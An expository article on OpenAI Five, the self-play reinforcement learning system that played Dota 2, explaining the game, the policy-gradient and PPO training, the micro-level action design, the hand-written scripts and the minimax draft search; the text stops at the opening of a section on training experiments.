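# OpenAI Five: learning team play in Dota 2 from micro-level actions

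## Dota 2 and the basics of reinforcement learning

OpenAI Five was a computer program that played the team video game Dota 2. It consisted of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one character, and it learned by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls it the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport. OpenAI, the company that built it, retired it from competition that same month.

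OpenAI Five is interesting mainly because it had so little structure. Its network issued short commands to its heroes several times a second, such as a move, an attack or a spell, and no separate part of it chose a plan. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2018), who worked on a very similar game at the Chinese company Tencent, thought this might be too hard for a network. They argued in *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI* that an explicit planning part was necessary.

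### A match of Dota 2

Dota 2, released by Valve in 2013, is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game. Two teams of five players compete on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own spells and weaknesses. Each base contains a large building called the ancient, and the team whose ancient is destroyed first loses. Kills and gold matter only to the extent that they help a team destroy the enemy's ancient.

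Three paths called lanes connect the two bases. Weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march down the lanes in waves from both sides and fight whatever they meet. Towers guard each lane and shoot at enemies in range. As *Off The Beaten Lane* (2017) explains, a tower takes no damage until the towers in front of it in the same lane are destroyed, and the enemy's ancient takes none until the last tower of at least one lane is destroyed. The number of destroyed towers is therefore the best rough measure of how far a match has progressed, and some teams avoid fights with enemy heroes and attack buildings instead.

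Heroes start weak and grow stronger by gaining experience, which improves their spells, and gold, which buys items. Most gold comes from creeps, and only the hero who lands the killing blow on a creep collects it (players call this last-hitting). Teammates cannot give each other gold, so a team must decide which heroes collect it and which give it up to protect them. A dead hero returns to the base after a delay, leaving the team one hero short until then. Berner and colleagues describe characters who struggle to kill a single creep early in a match and can kill many with one stroke by the end. A team that is losing fights in the tenth minute may therefore still win in the fortieth if it has spent the time collecting gold.

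Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, and the fog of war hides the rest of the map. Good players keep guessing where the hidden enemies are. If three enemy heroes vanish from view, they may be gathering gold in the jungle, the area between the lanes, or waiting behind the next row of trees.

Players pick their heroes in a draft before play begins, and no two players in a match can have the same hero. The game had 117 heroes when Berner and colleagues wrote their paper. Some combinations work far better than others, so a poor draft can put a team at a serious disadvantage from the start. OpenAI Five could play only 17 heroes, and the draft in its final matches was limited to those 17.

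A match lasts about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions per match. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in a game of Go. Valve also updates the game about once every two weeks, according to OpenAI (2018). Some of these updates changed heroes, items or the map, and a program has to adapt to such changes to play against people.

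The Tencent research uses Honor of Kings, a mobile game that Tencent publishes. It closely resembles Dota 2. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base on a map with three lanes, three towers in each lane, and jungle between the lanes. Players see only what is near their own team. Matches are shorter than in Dota 2, at about 20 minutes, and the game had more than 80 heroes when Wu and colleagues described it.

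### Micro and macro

Players of these games distinguish two kinds of skill. Micro is handling one's own hero from moment to moment, and macro is judging where heroes should be and what the team should try to take. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that micro-level execution requires accurate control and a sound understanding of what each spell does, while macro strategy includes the opening, choosing lanes and setting ambushes.

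Landing a spell is a clear example of micro. Many spells fly towards where the player aims and miss if the target steps aside, so the player has to judge the distance, guess where the enemy will move and press the key at the right moment. *Micro vs. Macro*, a guide for players from the esports organisation Dignitas, lists landing these "skillshots" as an example of micro, along with killing creeps efficiently.

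One example of macro is a tactic that OpenAI described in 2018 as the prevailing one among professionals. Each team has a "safe lane", the side lane where its heroes can normally farm with least danger. A team using the tactic gives up its own safe lane and sends its heroes to attack the enemy's, which is harder for the opponents to defend. It loses gold and perhaps a tower in its own lane, but hopes to take more in the enemy's. Carrying out this decision takes many actions by several heroes over some minutes, and the team may not know until much later whether it was right.

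The two kinds of skill overlap. Dignitas treats a player's number of deaths as a matter of micro, but warns that bad macro decisions can also lead to poor results here, since a hero who dies may have fought badly or may have been in the wrong place. In the same guide, Dignitas puts the use of most of a hero's extra spells under micro but leaves out Teleport, presumably because jumping across the map is a decision about where to be. OpenAI similarly noted that most commands in Dota 2 matter little on their own, but a single use of the item that carries a hero across the map can change the course of a game. So a micro-level action (one short command to one hero) can also be a strategic choice, and players carry out macro strategy (where heroes go and what the team pursues over minutes) only through such commands.

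### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results. In supervised learning, by contrast, the program learns to reproduce examples, such as the recorded games of good players. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the standard vocabulary.

The *agent* is the program that acts. At each step it receives an *observation* and returns an *action*. For OpenAI Five, the observation was a list of about 16,000 values describing what its team could see. The game then advances and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. Winning the match is the obvious thing to reward, though designers often add smaller rewards for events during the match.

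The *policy* is the function that maps what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each available action. For example, it might assign 70% to attacking, 20% to stepping back and the remaining 10% to everything else. The agent then picks an action at random according to these probabilities. This randomness lets the agent discover whether other actions work better, which it could never do if it always took the most probable one.

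Nobody wants an agent that grabs whatever reward is nearest, so training aims at the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, that sum (the *return*) is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Very small differences in $\gamma$ matter a great deal in a game with 20,000 steps. OpenAI gives two values from its training in 2018. At $\gamma = 0.998$ a reward loses half its weight for every 46 seconds of waiting, and at $\gamma = 0.9997$ for every five minutes. Suppose a hero sets off now on a manoeuvre that will bring down a tower in five minutes. With the lower value the tower counts for about 1% of its worth at the moment of setting off, which is next to nothing. With the higher value it counts for about half.

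Berner and colleagues express the same thing as a *horizon*,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. This is a somewhat longer measure than the half-life: a reward one horizon away still has about 37% of its weight, so the 46-second half-life corresponds to a horizon of about 67 seconds.

The *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation if it keeps following its current policy. In OpenAI Five, the same network produced both this estimate and the policy. Training compares results with the estimate because a team that is far ahead will collect plenty of reward almost whatever it does, and its latest action shouldn't get credit for all of it. The *advantage*, written $A$, is how much better an action turned out than the value function had predicted.

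Policy-gradient learning puts these pieces together. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps a record of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. For each recorded action, the training program estimates the advantage. It then adjusts the network's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable in situations of that kind and actions with a negative one less probable. In symbols, the direction of the adjustment is the average, over the recorded steps, of

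$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $s_t$ the situation and $a_t$ the action. The first factor is the change in parameters that would make the action likelier, and the second sets its size and its sign. Then the agent plays again with the new policy, and so on.

No one shows the agent a correct move at any point in this loop. This makes the method attractive but also difficult, because a won match contains thousands of commands, good and bad, and the reward does not identify which ones were responsible. A single match is very weak evidence about any one command. The effects of chance average out only over a great many matches, which is one reason OpenAI's training needed so many.

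OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO removes the incentive to push an action's probability beyond a narrow range in one round of learning, so a lucky or unlucky batch of games is less likely to ruin a policy that was working. OpenAI Five also uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network with a memory that it updates at every step and carries over to the next. Memory is nearly indispensable in a game with fog of war, because an enemy who walked out of sight ten seconds ago is still somewhere nearby.

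### A scale for skill

OpenAI could not test its agents against professional teams every day, so it tracked their progress with TrueSkill, which computes ratings from game results. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) compares TrueSkill to the Elo rating in chess. Berner and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the rating of an agent that plays at random. A side rated about 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins roughly 80% of the time.

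A bot that follows fixed rules written by OpenAI's programmers scores about 105 on this scale. It can beat beginners but not amateurs. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scores 254. That leaves room for a series of about eighteen agents above the scripted bot, each of which scores 8.3 points more than the one before and beats it four times in five.

To rate a new version of OpenAI Five, OpenAI had it play 750 games against reference agents of similar strength, chosen from a pool of 83. Nearly all of these were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and none was a human team, so a rating shows how a version performs against other versions and only indirectly how it would perform against people. All the agents also had to play the latest version of Dota 2, which put the older ones at a disadvantage because they had trained under earlier rules. Some of the rise in rating from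 105 to 254 will be due to this bias, which Berner and colleagues acknowledge but don't quantify. These ratings also can't be compared with the 90 that OpenAI gave the best version of its earlier program for one-against-one play, because that program played a different game against different opponents.

### From 2017 to 2019

The project was in public view for only a short time. Two of its milestones, in August 2017 and August 2018, took place at The International, Valve's annual Dota 2 world championship.

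- 11 August 2017: OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot for one-against-one matches that had just beaten Dendi, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International. Five weeks earlier it had barely managed its first win against a semi-professional tester.
- 25 June 2018: OpenAI presented the five-player system, which had begun to beat amateur teams under restricted rules. The training run that produced the final agent started five days later.
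- 22 and 23 August 2018: OpenAI Five lost both its games against top players at The International in Vancouver, after holding what OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) calls a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each.
- 13 April 2019: It beat OG by two games to none. Li and colleagues place this win at The International 2018, but that was the tournament at which OG had become champions.
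- 15 April 2019: OpenAI (2019) announced that it was retiring the system as a competitor. One last event, four days of games open to the public, followed from 18 to 21 April, and OpenAI switched off the training run on the 22nd.
- 13 December 2019: Berner and colleagues published their paper, with the technical account of the system and the experiments behind it.

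## How OpenAI Five chose its actions

Valve lets programmers write computer-controlled players, or bots, for Dota 2. Valve Developer Community's *Dota Bot Scripting* describes how the bots that come with the game make decisions at three levels. The team level determines how much the team should attack, defend or collect gold in each lane. Each bot then scores a list of modes, such as retreating, farming or pushing a tower, and adopts the one with the highest score. Finally, the active mode issues actions, such as moving to a location, attacking a unit or using an ability, which correspond loosely to mouse clicks or button presses. Programmers can also bypass the first two levels and issue every action directly.

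OpenAI Five worked in this last way. A policy models the game at the micro level if each of its outputs is one short command to one hero, and if it does not first choose a lane, a region or an objective that then steers the command. In symbols, such a policy is

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the observations so far and $a_t$ is a single command. A hierarchical model, one with a strategy layer, adds a variable $g_t$ for the macro decision and chooses in two stages:

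$$\pi(g_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, g_t)$$

This definition covers only the form of the output. The network's memory may still contain something like a plan, even though the network never outputs one.

### What the network observed

Each of the five copies of the network received a new list of numbers every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. Berner and colleagues count 1,200 categorical values in the list, such as the type of a unit or the name of an item, and 14,534 measurements and yes-or-no values. OpenAI used these numbers instead of images because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power the project needed.

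Most of the list describes units, with places for 189 of them. Each team has places for 5 heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier, and the other 15 places are for neutral creatures. (A ward is an object that a hero plants to watch the ground around it, and the courier is an animal that carries items from the shop to the heroes.) For every unit, the network gets 43 measurements, including its position, the direction it faces, its speed, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 steps (about two seconds). These measurements make up 8,127 of the values. Heroes have further entries for their level, their items and the state of each spell. The rest of the list covers the terrain near the hero, a coarse map of ten by ten tiles, several clocks and the hero's own previous action.

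Unused places contain zeros. If more units of one kind are in view than the list has places for, the program keeps those closest to the team's heroes. When an enemy hero walks into the fog, the list keeps the hero's last visible values and adds the time since then. The network must infer from these how far the hero could have gone. Teammates share vision in Dota 2, so the five lists are nearly identical. They differ in a few entries, such as each unit's distance from the hero that the copy controls, and an extra input identifies that hero.

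### From observation to command

The network combines the new observation with its memory and picks a *primary action*, the verb of the command. There are at most 30: doing nothing, moving, attacking, using one of the hero's spells or items, and a few that depend on the situation. Simple hand-written filters first remove those that make no sense at that moment, such as a spell that is still recharging or an attack with no valid target nearby. In the two games against OG, an average of 8.1 primary actions remained. The network assigns a probability to each remaining action and draws one according to those probabilities.

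It also outputs three parameters:

- *Delay*, a number from 0 to 3, sets which of the next four frames the command takes effect on.
- *Unit selection* picks one of the 189 units as the target.
- *Offset* picks a spot on a grid of 9 by 9 cells. Both coordinates run from −4 to +4, and the grid is centred on either the hero or the target unit, depending on the command.

The network produces a value for every parameter at every step, whether or not the command needs it. Moving requires no target unit, so the program discards the unit that the network picked, and training has to discard it too. If a hero walks away from a fight and survives while its unused unit output happens to point at an enemy creep, ordinary policy-gradient learning would make the network more likely to target that creep in similar situations, although the choice had no effect. Over many games such adjustments only add noise,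 so OpenAI masked them out.

In early versions, the parts of a command did not always fit together. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the network computed its outputs independently, so it could pair a spell meant for an ally with an enemy target. A network diagram that OpenAI (2018) dated 6 August adds a link from the chosen primary action to the choice of target, and the final system kept this link. The network first selects the spell, then uses that choice to select a target.

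OpenAI added a delay parameter to the model's actions because some manoeuvres in Dota 2 depend on the exact frame, and the system acted only on every fourth one. Berner and colleagues found that the model did not learn to use the parameter, and that acting on the first of the four frames worked better. The hardware setup added a further lag because the game kept running while the network computed, so each action was based on the observation from one step earlier. This affects the system's reaction time, which matters for comparisons with human players.

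OpenAI Five could act 7.5 times a second, or 450 times a minute, but the June 2018 version averaged 150 to 170 actions a minute. It presumably did nothing new at nearly two-thirds of its opportunities to act.

### Shrapnel and a plain move

The hero Sniper has a spell called Shrapnel, which rains projectiles on an area and hurts enemies inside it. Suppose an enemy hero with little health is running from Sniper towards its own tower. The observation includes the enemy's position, direction, speed and falling health, and the fact that Shrapnel is ready. Shrapnel therefore stays on the filtered list, along with moving, attacking and a few other actions. The network might give Shrapnel a probability of 60% and draw it.

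The network then has to choose where to cast Shrapnel. It cannot output a map position directly for this spell, so it selects a unit, here the fleeing hero, and an offset from that unit. The offset might be two cells toward the tower, so that the enemy runs into the projectiles. With a delay of 0, the complete output is "Shrapnel, this enemy, (+2, 0), now". The program adds the offset to the enemy's position and orders the game to cast the spell there. About a tenth of a second later, the next observation arrives and the network chooses again, with the spell now in use and its last action among the inputs.

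A move is simpler because the program reads only the delay and the offset, which it measures here from the hero itself. An output of "move, (−3, +1), now" sends Sniper to a spot three cells to one side and one cell up. The command is the same whether Sniper is retreating, chasing someone or setting off for another lane. Crossing the map on foot takes a long series of such moves, and the network could abandon the journey at any step. A human player, by contrast, can click on a distant point and look elsewhere while the hero walks there.

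### How many actions there were

Multiplying the largest number of values for each part gives the ceiling that Berner and colleagues report:

$$30 \times 4 \times 189 \times 81 = 1{,}837{,}080$$

The network scores the primary actions, the delays, the units and the two offset coordinates separately. This takes about $30 + 4 + 189 + 9 + 9 = 241$ scores, plus some for the special cases below, instead of one for each possible combination. The network then draws one value from each group to form the complete command.

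The ceiling is also far above the number of actions a hero could take at any moment. Berner and colleagues counted the available actions at each step of the games against OG and found averages between 8,000 and 80,000, depending on the hero. Their six types of command explain both the gap and the spread. The last column of the table multiplies the parameters for each type, which gives an upper limit because many of the 189 units will be absent or invalid as targets.

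| Type | Example | Parameters in use | Combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | Switching the item Power Treads | Delay | 4 |
| Point | Move | Delay, offset from own hero | 324 |
| Unit | Attack | Delay, unit | 756 |
| Unit and offset | Shrapnel | Delay, unit, offset from that unit | 61,236 |
| Teleport | Town Portal Scroll | Delay, teleport unit, offset from that unit | 61,236 |
| Ward | Placing an Observer Ward | Delay, ward offset | 324 |

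The ceiling is exactly 30 times 61,236, a total that assumes every command has as many options as Shrapnel. A hero who can move, attack and cast three spells at units has at most $324 + 4 \times 756 = 3{,}348$ options. Adding Shrapnel raises that maximum to 64,584. One spell can therefore account for nearly all of a hero's options, and heroes with similar numbers of spells can have very different totals.

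Berner and colleagues compare their action counts with about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and 250 in Go. The comparison makes Dota 2 look harder than it is in this respect, because casting Shrapnel one cell further left, or one frame later, often makes no difference, whereas two chess moves usually lead to different positions. The delay parameter also multiplies every count by four, though the network never learned to use it. Without it, the averages would be about 2,000 to 20,000.

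OpenAI's June 2018 announcement gives quite different numbers. It says each hero had 170,000 possible actions, of which about 1,000 were valid at an average step. The numbers differ partly because the figure of 1,000 leaves out what OpenAI calls "the continuous parts", which must mean mainly the positions on the ground, while the later averages include all 81 cells of the grid. Without the grid, Shrapnel has 756 combinations instead of 61,236. OpenAI did not publish how it calculated the 170,000.

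The system itself had also changed. The network diagram that OpenAI (2018) dated 6 June has eight outputs: the primary action, two coordinates for spells, two for movement, a teleport destination, the delay and the target unit. It has no output for wards because OpenAI's rules excluded them from the game until July. The final version also supported more heroes and items.

The number of observed values fell from 20,000 in June to about 16,000 at the end, even though OpenAI kept adding new information. Judging by the two diagrams, one reason may be that the network received the distance from each unit to every allied and enemy hero in June, but only the distance to the hero it was controlling in August.

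### Single commands with strategic effects

Teleporting with a Town Portal Scroll is the hardest case for the definition above, because a single command carries out a macro decision. It still counts as a micro-level action because it is one command to one hero, with the same kinds of parameter as Shrapnel. Placing a ward and buying back a dead hero also count as micro-level actions.

OpenAI found that it could not treat the first two exactly like other commands. A single output for choosing target units learned to aim spells and attacks very well. But heroes teleport far less often than they cast spells or attack, so nearly all the training signal for a shared output would have come from fights. A good target in a fight is something like a weak enemy within reach, while a good teleport destination is likely to be far away and depends on events across the map. Berner and colleagues expected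 the training signal from fights to outweigh the signal from teleports, so they gave teleporting its own output for the target unit. The program uses that output only when the primary action is a teleport.

OpenAI first trained the system to place wards without such a separation, so the same output decided where a hero walked and where it put a ward. OpenAI (2018) reported in August that the bot often dropped wards seemingly in the direction it was trying to go. The team hypothesized that the shared output devoted its capacity mainly to movement, which is far more common. The engineers then copied that part of the network, including its parameters, and used one copy for movement and the other for wards. Both copies gave the same answers at first, but training could then change one without affecting the other.

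The separate output did not immediately make the system good at warding. Later that month OpenAI Five lost to the Brazilian team paiN at The International, and Synced (2018) listed wards in the wrong positions among its mistakes. Ward placement is hard to learn from reward in any case, because a ward helps only if an enemy later walks past and the team uses the warning.

Buyback lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. This can save a base under attack, or waste gold that the team will need later. The command has no target, so it needed no special output, and until December 2018 a hand-written rule decided when to use it. When OpenAI first gave the network this decision, the network used buyback less effectively than the rule had. Both sides in a training game were copies of the same system, so allies and enemies alike now misused buyback. The network began adapting the rest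 of its strategy to these games, and its overall skill dropped. OpenAI solved this by giving the network control of buyback in a small share of training games and gradually raising that share.

OpenAI's engineers used some judgement about strategy when they designed the network to treat choosing a teleport destination as a different problem from choosing whom to attack. They did not build a strategy layer, which would produce a decision that guides later commands, such as "defend the top lane" for the next half minute. The teleport output determines only where one hero lands, and the network can select any action at the next step.

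### What hand-written rules decided

Berner and colleagues list four kinds of decisions that hand-written scripts, rather than the network, still controlled when OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

Each hero bought its lasting items in a fixed order. A separate rule kept a certain stock of consumables, such as healing items, and replaced them after use until a set time in the match. During training, OpenAI randomly varied the orders so that the network would face opponents with different equipment. It added items that people usually buy for each hero, which was the system's only use of data from human games.

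*Improving spells.* A hero who gains a level can strengthen one spell. The program followed a fixed schedule for each hero, again with random changes during training.

*Arranging items.* A hero can use only the six items in its inventory and can carry up to three more in a backpack. A rule kept roughly the six most valuable items in the inventory.

*Controlling the courier.* A small program with a fixed set of states steered it.

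The division between scripted and learned behavior was not entirely clear. Berner and colleagues also list purchasing among the primary actions available near a shop, without explaining how this fits with the scripted buying. And the script for buying wards depended on the network. Human teams usually leave ward buying to their poorest heroes, and the script copied this custom. It identified those heroes using a prediction, made from the network's memory, of how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the match.

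Most of the scripts survived for historical reasons. At the start of the project the network controlled only a few actions, and OpenAI gradually handed over more. Every transfer took engineering work, and the network could quickly learn never to use a new action, so it would never discover the rare situations in which the action helps. After the defeats at The International in August 2018, OpenAI still listed removing the last scripts among the things it needed to do. It later stopped removing them because the system was beating the best players anyway. Berner and colleagues believe that the agent could have become stronger without the scripts, but they did not test this.

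The scripts also affected how the system played. Until mid-August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, which brought healing items so steadily that wounded heroes could keep attacking instead of going home. OpenAI traced the system's high-pressure style to this. The network learned the style, but the courier rule and scripted deliveries made it effective. The scripts also make it harder to tell which mistakes were the network's. Synced's list of mistakes against paiN includes poor item choices, which came from rules that OpenAI's programmers had written.

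### The draft

At first, the system did not need to draft heroes. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) described matches in which both sides played the same five heroes. OpenAI later trained the network on random line-ups. The network never learned to draft by reinforcement learning; a separate search program picked the heroes.

The search relied on a part of the network that estimates the probability of winning. OpenAI had added this output in late June 2018 to track the system's estimate of its chances during games. At the start of a match, games differ in little but their heroes, so the estimate for the opening frames is in effect a rating of the line-ups. In August, OpenAI spent a week building an artificial first frame for every possible pairing of teams, recording the estimates and writing a search over them.

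There were few enough pairings to examine all of them. With 17 heroes available, one team can have any 5 of the 17 and the other any 5 of the remaining 12:

$$\binom{17}{5} \times \binom{12}{5} = 6{,}188 \times 792 = 4{,}900{,}896$$

OpenAI's figure in August 2018 was 11 million pairings, because the pool then had 18 heroes. OpenAI removed one of them, Lich, after a Dota 2 update changed his abilities significantly. With all 117 heroes in the game, there would be tens of quadrillions of pairings, so the method depended on the small pool.

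The program chose its picks by minimax, a standard method for games in which two sides take turns. It starts from complete line-ups, where the estimated probability of winning is known, and works backwards. If $V(s)$ is the value of a partial draft $s$, then

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_h V(s + h) & \text{if OpenAI Five picks next} \\ \min_h V(s + h) & \text{if the opponents pick next} \end{cases}$$

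where $h$ runs over the heroes still available. In other words, the program picks the hero that leaves it best off if the opponents answer as well as they can. Whenever the opponents choose anything less than the best answer, the value rises. In the first game against OG, the human team's first pick raised it from 52.8% to 65.1%, and their second and third picks raised it further. Their last two left it unchanged, which means that the program rated them as the best available.

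These percentages are estimates from games between copies of OpenAI Five, so they reflect how good a hero is when OpenAI Five plays it against opponents who play the same way. The program rated Earthshaker poorly, for example, although human players think better of him. Berner and colleagues explain that their agent had trouble with the geometry of one of his spells, Fissure. That is a good reason for OpenAI Five not to pick Earthshaker, but the estimate may be much too low for a human opponent who uses Fissure well. People and OpenAI Five also play Riki, one of OG's last two picks, very differently, so the 0% change for that pick is hard to interpret.

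The estimates still matched the results of two games at a public match in August 2018. In the first game, OpenAI Five drafted its own line-up and estimated a 95% chance of winning, while human observers thought the teams were about even. It won in under 22 minutes. In a later game, the audience chose a deliberately bad line-up for the system, which estimated a 2.9% chance of winning and lost. Two games can't show whether such estimates are accurate, but they suggest that the draft gave the system a considerable advantage before play began.

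### Whether the system was purely micro-level

Within a match, every choice the learned policy made was a single command. It had no output that selected a lane, a region or an objective to guide those commands. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that OpenAI trained the system "directly on micro level action space", but they overstate the point when they say it tried to learn the entire game through micro-level play. People fixed the items and the order of the spells in advance, and the draft was a strategic decision that an explicit search made before the policy took its first action.

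None of these parts determined where heroes went or which tower they attacked, so OpenAI Five is a fair test of whether a network can learn those decisions without a strategy layer, though a weaker test of whether it can learn all of Dota 2. A micro-level interface can also be combined with a strategy layer. Wu and colleagues used a network almost identical to the one in OpenAI's June 2018 diagram for their own micro-level commands, with teleporting removed, and placed their planning part on top of it.

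## Training by self-play

OpenAI Five started with random parameters and learned by playing against copies of itself. OpenAI reported that by April 2019 these matches added up to about 45,000 years of game time. At 45 minutes a match, that is roughly half a billion matches.

### The training loop

OpenAI ran the training on a system called Rapid, which split the work between several groups of machines. Berner and colleagues describe a loop that works roughly like this:

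1. Rollout machines, which are ordinary processors (CPUs), run the matches. They run Dota 2 at about half its normal speed, because OpenAI found that it could then fit slightly more than twice as many matches on the same machines.
2. At each step, a rollout machine sends its observations to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs). These run the network on about 60 observations at a time and send back the commands.
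3. After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, the rollout machine sends a record of what happened to a second pool of GPUs, the optimizers. Each optimizer keeps the records in a buffer, draws random samples from it and computes how the parameters should change. The optimizers then average their answers and all make the same change.
4. After 32 such changes, the optimizers publish a new version of the parameters, and the GPUs that choose the commands download it.

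The last step happens about once a minute. A 45-minute match takes 90 minutes at half speed, so the heroes finish it with a policy dozens of versions newer than the one they started with.

The optimizers use PPO. They look for parameters that increase the average, over the recorded steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

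where $A_t$ is the advantage of the action, $\rho_t$ compares its probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that chose it, and "clip" cuts $\rho_t$ off at the two limits. OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose the network gave a command a probability of 50%, issued it, and the result was better than expected. Raising the probability to 60% increases the expression, but going further adds nothing. If the result was worse than expected, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 40%.

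The final network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units. Each sample in the buffer covers 16 consecutive steps, or about two seconds of play, and training traces the effects of the network's memory back no further than that. An optimizer processed 120 samples at a time. At the peak there were 1,536 optimizers, so one change to the parameters drew on

$$120 \times 16 \times 1{,}536 = 2{,}949{,}120$$

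timesteps, each with the commands of five heroes. That is 109 hours of Dota 2. (The table of settings in the same paper has a slightly higher maximum of 3,145,728, because some optimizers could take 128 samples.) By early April 2019 the run had reached version 220,000, which means that OpenAI had changed the parameters about seven million times.

Much of the hardware only ran the game. OpenAI Five used between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs, besides the optimizers and a similar number of GPUs for choosing commands. OpenAI explained in June 2018 that computing one frame of Dota 2 takes milliseconds, while updating the board in a chess or Go program takes nanoseconds.

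### Self-play, imitation and leagues

In self-play, an agent's opponents are current or past copies of itself. They improve as the agent does, which *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, calls an automatic curriculum. In OpenAI Five's first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. Learning could start from there because an agent that hits anything at all has an edge over one that only wanders. Within hours the heroes were collecting gold in the lanes, and within days they were moving between lanes to gain an advantage.

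Imitation learning starts from recordings of people instead. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players and only then played against itself. Recordings give an agent a good start, but Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that small errors compound, because an imperfect copy drifts into situations that the recordings rarely cover and makes larger errors there. A self-playing agent practises in the situations that its own mistakes produce, but it needs an enormous number of games and has no particular reason to learn how people play.

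AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then trained in a league of agents. Its main agents trained to be strong all-round players, while others, called exploiters, trained to beat particular groups of agents in the league and so expose their weaknesses. OpenAI Five instead trained a single agent against current and earlier versions of itself, none of which was trained specifically to find its weaknesses.

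### Past opponents

An agent that trains only against its current version can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it could switch from always playing rock to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time. In Dota 2, an agent might forget how to stop an early attack because its current version never attacks early. OpenAI calls this strategy collapse. To guard against it, OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions.

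Each past version $i$ has a quality score $q_i$, and the program picks it as an opponent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

(a softmax). After every ten versions the current one joins the pool, with a score equal to the highest already there. If the current agent beats version $i$, that version's score falls:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the current agent loses, nothing changes.

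Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often a version plays. If the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, the average change in its score per game against the pool is

$$-\,p_i \, w_i \, \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = -\frac{\eta\, w_i}{N}$$

so a version that the agent always beats loses points twice as fast as one it beats half the time, regardless of how often either gets picked. Weak old versions therefore fade from the pool. Scores never rise, though, so if the agent forgets how to beat some old version, that version becomes a more frequent opponent only as the scores of the others fall. Berner and colleagues found that recent versions dominated the choice while the agent was improving quickly, and that the choice spread over many older ones when progress slowed.

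OpenAI did not publish a training run without past opponents, so it is unclear how much playing against them helped. A more recent result suggests that an agent can sometimes do without them. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent only against its current self. It beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a strategy game with fog of war, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. But the version they entered used an average of the parameters from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They suggest that this average retains skills against opponents the newest version no longer meets, which would make it a partial substitute for a pool of past opponents. Generals.io is also much simpler than Dota 2, and they trained only for one-against-one games, so OpenAI Five may still have needed its pool.

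### Randomized games

A related weakness of self-play is that two copies of an agent may visit only a small part of the game. OpenAI saw this in March 2017, when its first agent for one-against-one play could beat other bots but not people. The team then randomized properties such as the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent started to beat people. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the randomization and the player began to lose.

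OpenAI Five's training reused these random starting conditions and added others. Each game used a random line-up of heroes, and for part of the game heroes received a penalty for leaving their randomly assigned lanes.

OpenAI also randomized the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral creature that waits at a fixed place on the map. Early in training the heroes were far too weak to kill Roshan at full health, so they would have learned to avoid it and kept avoiding it even once they were strong enough to win. With its health set anywhere from zero to the full value, a few hits were enough in some games, and the heroes could discover early on that killing Roshan was worthwhile.

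Random changes to each hero's scripted shopping list added further variety by deleting some items and inserting others that people often buy. These changes were the only use of data from human games, but the lists themselves and the choice of what to reward also drew on human knowledge.

The training objective also included an entropy bonus, which favoured policies that spread their probability over several actions. This kept the agent from settling on one behaviour too early. The usual weight of 0.01 worked best in early training. The agent learned more slowly with no bonus, and its actions were too random with a much larger one. OpenAI lowered the weight to 0.001 later in the run.

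### Experiments on the training system

OpenAI could not afford to repeat the full run with different settings. Berner and colleagues instead compared short runs of about a week with 64 optimizers, changing one setting at a time. They measured the effect as

$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to reach TrueSkill } T}{\text{versions the experiment needs to reach TrueSkill } T}$$

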